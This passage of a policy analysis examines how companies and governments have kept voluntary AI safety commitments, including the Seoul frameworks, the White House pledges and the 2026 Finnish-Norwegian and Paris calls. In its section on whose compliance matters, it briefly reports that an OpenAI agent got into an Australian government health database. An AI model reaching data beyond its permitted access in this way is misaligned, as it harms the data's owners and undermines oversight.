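| Published none (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Twelve of the 20 companies (60%) had done what they promised. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit, and the Seoul text drew on them. For those three the promise was shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, because they only had to continue what they were doing. Nine of the other 17 (53%) published a framework.

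All three Chinese signatories are in the last row, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also points out. Their government stayed out of the Seoul declaration and the Network, so exclusion may have played a part. But the same row also contains an American company, a French company and an institute from the United Arab Emirates. Three Chinese firms are too few to separate the effect of exclusion from that of size, language or commercial priorities.

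A published framework may still commit a company to very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could have avoided much of the shortfall.

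The wording explains many of the low marks. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause, used undefined terms such as "severe", or left open who would make the decision. Some compared their risks with those of competitors, which would let all companies lower their standards together. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter risk management. They scored documents without checking what the companies do, so a company could behave better or worse than its framework.

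Promises can also change after publication. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without a clear explanation. Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 and reached version 3.4 later that year, according to METR's *Published company policies*. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged the company to reverse part of version 3.0. Frequent revision is sensible for a fast-moving technology, but outsiders checking a promise need to know which version applied at the time.

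The earlier promises that companies made to the White House in 2023 had similar results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on their disclosures about eight commitments. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. For protecting models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some may protect their models well but disclose little, since details could help thieves.

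Laws are now strengthening some of these promises. A California statute allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a large developer's own framework, though lawyers do not yet know what counts as a violation. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code that requires them to send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The Future of Life Institute noted that five leading companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Market access may be securing compliance that the summit promise could not, as it did for drug patents. Companies also had a voice in the Seoul text from the beginning.

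### Two calls in the autumn of 2026

Two groups of governments tried to go further in 2026. Finland and Norway launched their Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September, during the UN General Assembly. On 9 November, French president Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

| | Finland and Norway's call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories | 20 countries and the European Commission | Six countries, ten companies and four research or campaign groups |
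| Duties for developers | Mandatory testing before release, and independent evaluation | Disclosure of known risks, ways to shut models down, and outside evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Plans for governments | Common standards, shared reporting of serious incidents, and possibly a new international institution | A common framework for evaluation, faster alerts and protection for whistleblowers |
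| Provision for other regions | Access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation | Test methods and results that more regions can use |
| Absent at the launch | The US, China, the UK, India, France and Japan, among others | The US, China, Google and Meta, among others |

Finland and Norway attracted a wide group of countries. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) reports 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. Perspektif's Turkish-language report *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) gives 26 countries four days later. Eleven of the first 20 were European, but the group also included Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

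Their signatures suggest that countries don't have to choose between safety and development, or between rival forums. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan had all joined China's WAICO that summer. The text published by Finland's president may have helped, because it calls for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. It covers only the most capable models but includes something poorer governments had been requesting.

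Five of the Network's ten members (Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore) joined the Finnish call at its launch. Belonging to a network that tests AI models was therefore a poor guide to who would ask for compulsory testing.

The Paris Call has a shorter list of governments, and the published versions differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and says the list remained open. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but lists nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. The Canadian version also leaves verification out of the urgent priorities, while the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include it.

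OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, so it covers some of the firms whose behaviour it addresses. Mistral also signed, although it had been on METR's list of companies without a framework. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion but his government did not sign. The text contains no common limits on risk, and the French group CeSIA complained that it "lacks teeth".

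The two texts illustrate the trade-off that Downs and colleagues described. The Finnish call is deeper, and no company signed it. Companies did sign the Paris Call, but it qualifies the duty that would constrain them most with "where appropriate". Chesterman similarly remarks that companies across the industry increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals.

Companies can also choose which promises to sign, and so look cooperative while avoiding the ones they like least. Google and Meta stayed out of the Paris Call, but weeks earlier they had joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI in a voluntary commitment at the White House. That commitment includes outside audits and supervision by company boards, according to a Korean news report, *오픈AI·앤트로픽·메타, AI 안전도 '감사' 받는다* (유, 2026). *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse)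 reports that in early December Google also signed ten principles for "responsible development", which a British foundation had drafted after a meeting with King Charles.

### Whose compliance matters?

How much it matters to leave countries out depends on the risk. A few companies can cause or prevent some harms, while a ministry in any country can cause or prevent others.

| Risk | Whose conduct matters most | What exclusion could do |
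|---|---|---|
| A company loses control of a model it is developing | The developer, and the government that can inspect it, above all in the US and China | Little through countries without such developers; more if China stays outside the main testing body |
| Attackers use a model that anyone can download | The developer, every country where attackers work, and the owners of weak computer systems | Warnings and tests may not reach the countries that need them |
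| Someone uses AI to help make a biological weapon | Developers, laboratories and DNA suppliers in many countries | One uncooperative or poorly equipped government can leave a gap |
| Software wrongly denies welfare or credit | The ministry or lender that uses it | A government may see no reason to apply a rule that ignores its circumstances |
| A medical chatbot fails in a local language | The developer and the health service that buys it | Nobody tests the language, so neither knows that there is a problem |

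For rules on training the most capable models, the argument that exclusion weakens compliance has little force for most developing countries. Togo cannot break such a rule because nobody there trains these models, but its government can still suffer if others break it. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia belongs to the Network and had signed the Finnish call two days earlier, but neither gave it control over an American company's agent.

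Outsiders matter more in the second and third rows, and will probably matter even more as open models improve. Preventing a biological attack requires many countries to check orders for dangerous DNA and investigate suspicious laboratories. The FATF's experience suggests that threats could get those governments to pass laws, but an understaffed regulator with a copied law would not stop much. Training and equipment would help such regulators more than threats would.

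In welfare and credit, the government that should comply is often the one causing the harm, as in Telangana, so giving it a seat at an international meeting may do little for the people it harmed.

### Why AI offers no clean test yet

A clean test would compare how officials acted in similar countries that faced the same demanding rule, where some countries had a say in writing it and others did not. None of the current AI agreements allows this comparison. Most are voluntary, so a researcher cannot say what would count as a breach. The Council of Europe's convention is not yet in force. The two calls are weeks old, and neither created an inspector.

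If someone found that members of a club behaved better than outsiders, the club might still have chosen members that would have behaved well anyway. Suppose 40 of 100 countries would test advanced AI systems whatever anyone else did, because they have the staff and the money. A club admits 30 of those 40 and ten others. A year later, 30 of its 40 members (75%) run tests, compared with ten of the 60 outsiders (17%). Membership looks very effective even though it has changed nobody's behaviour.

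If a group's members promise only to keep doing what they already do, they will have a perfect record, but that record won't show whether outsiders would have kept a harder promise. The three companies that had frameworks before Seoul are an example.

The White House has set the first dates that outsiders can check. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Those companies influenced their own commitments, so the result will provide some evidence about compliance by insiders.

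The Network's testing guides offer a small natural comparison between governments. Kenya helped run the joint tests and Ethiopia did not, but both could use the free guides when they buy AI systems. If only Kenyan officials use them, the reason could be Kenya's part in the work, or that its institutions were already stronger when it was invited. Researchers could reduce that doubt by recording what both countries' regulators do now, before the Network admits anyone else.
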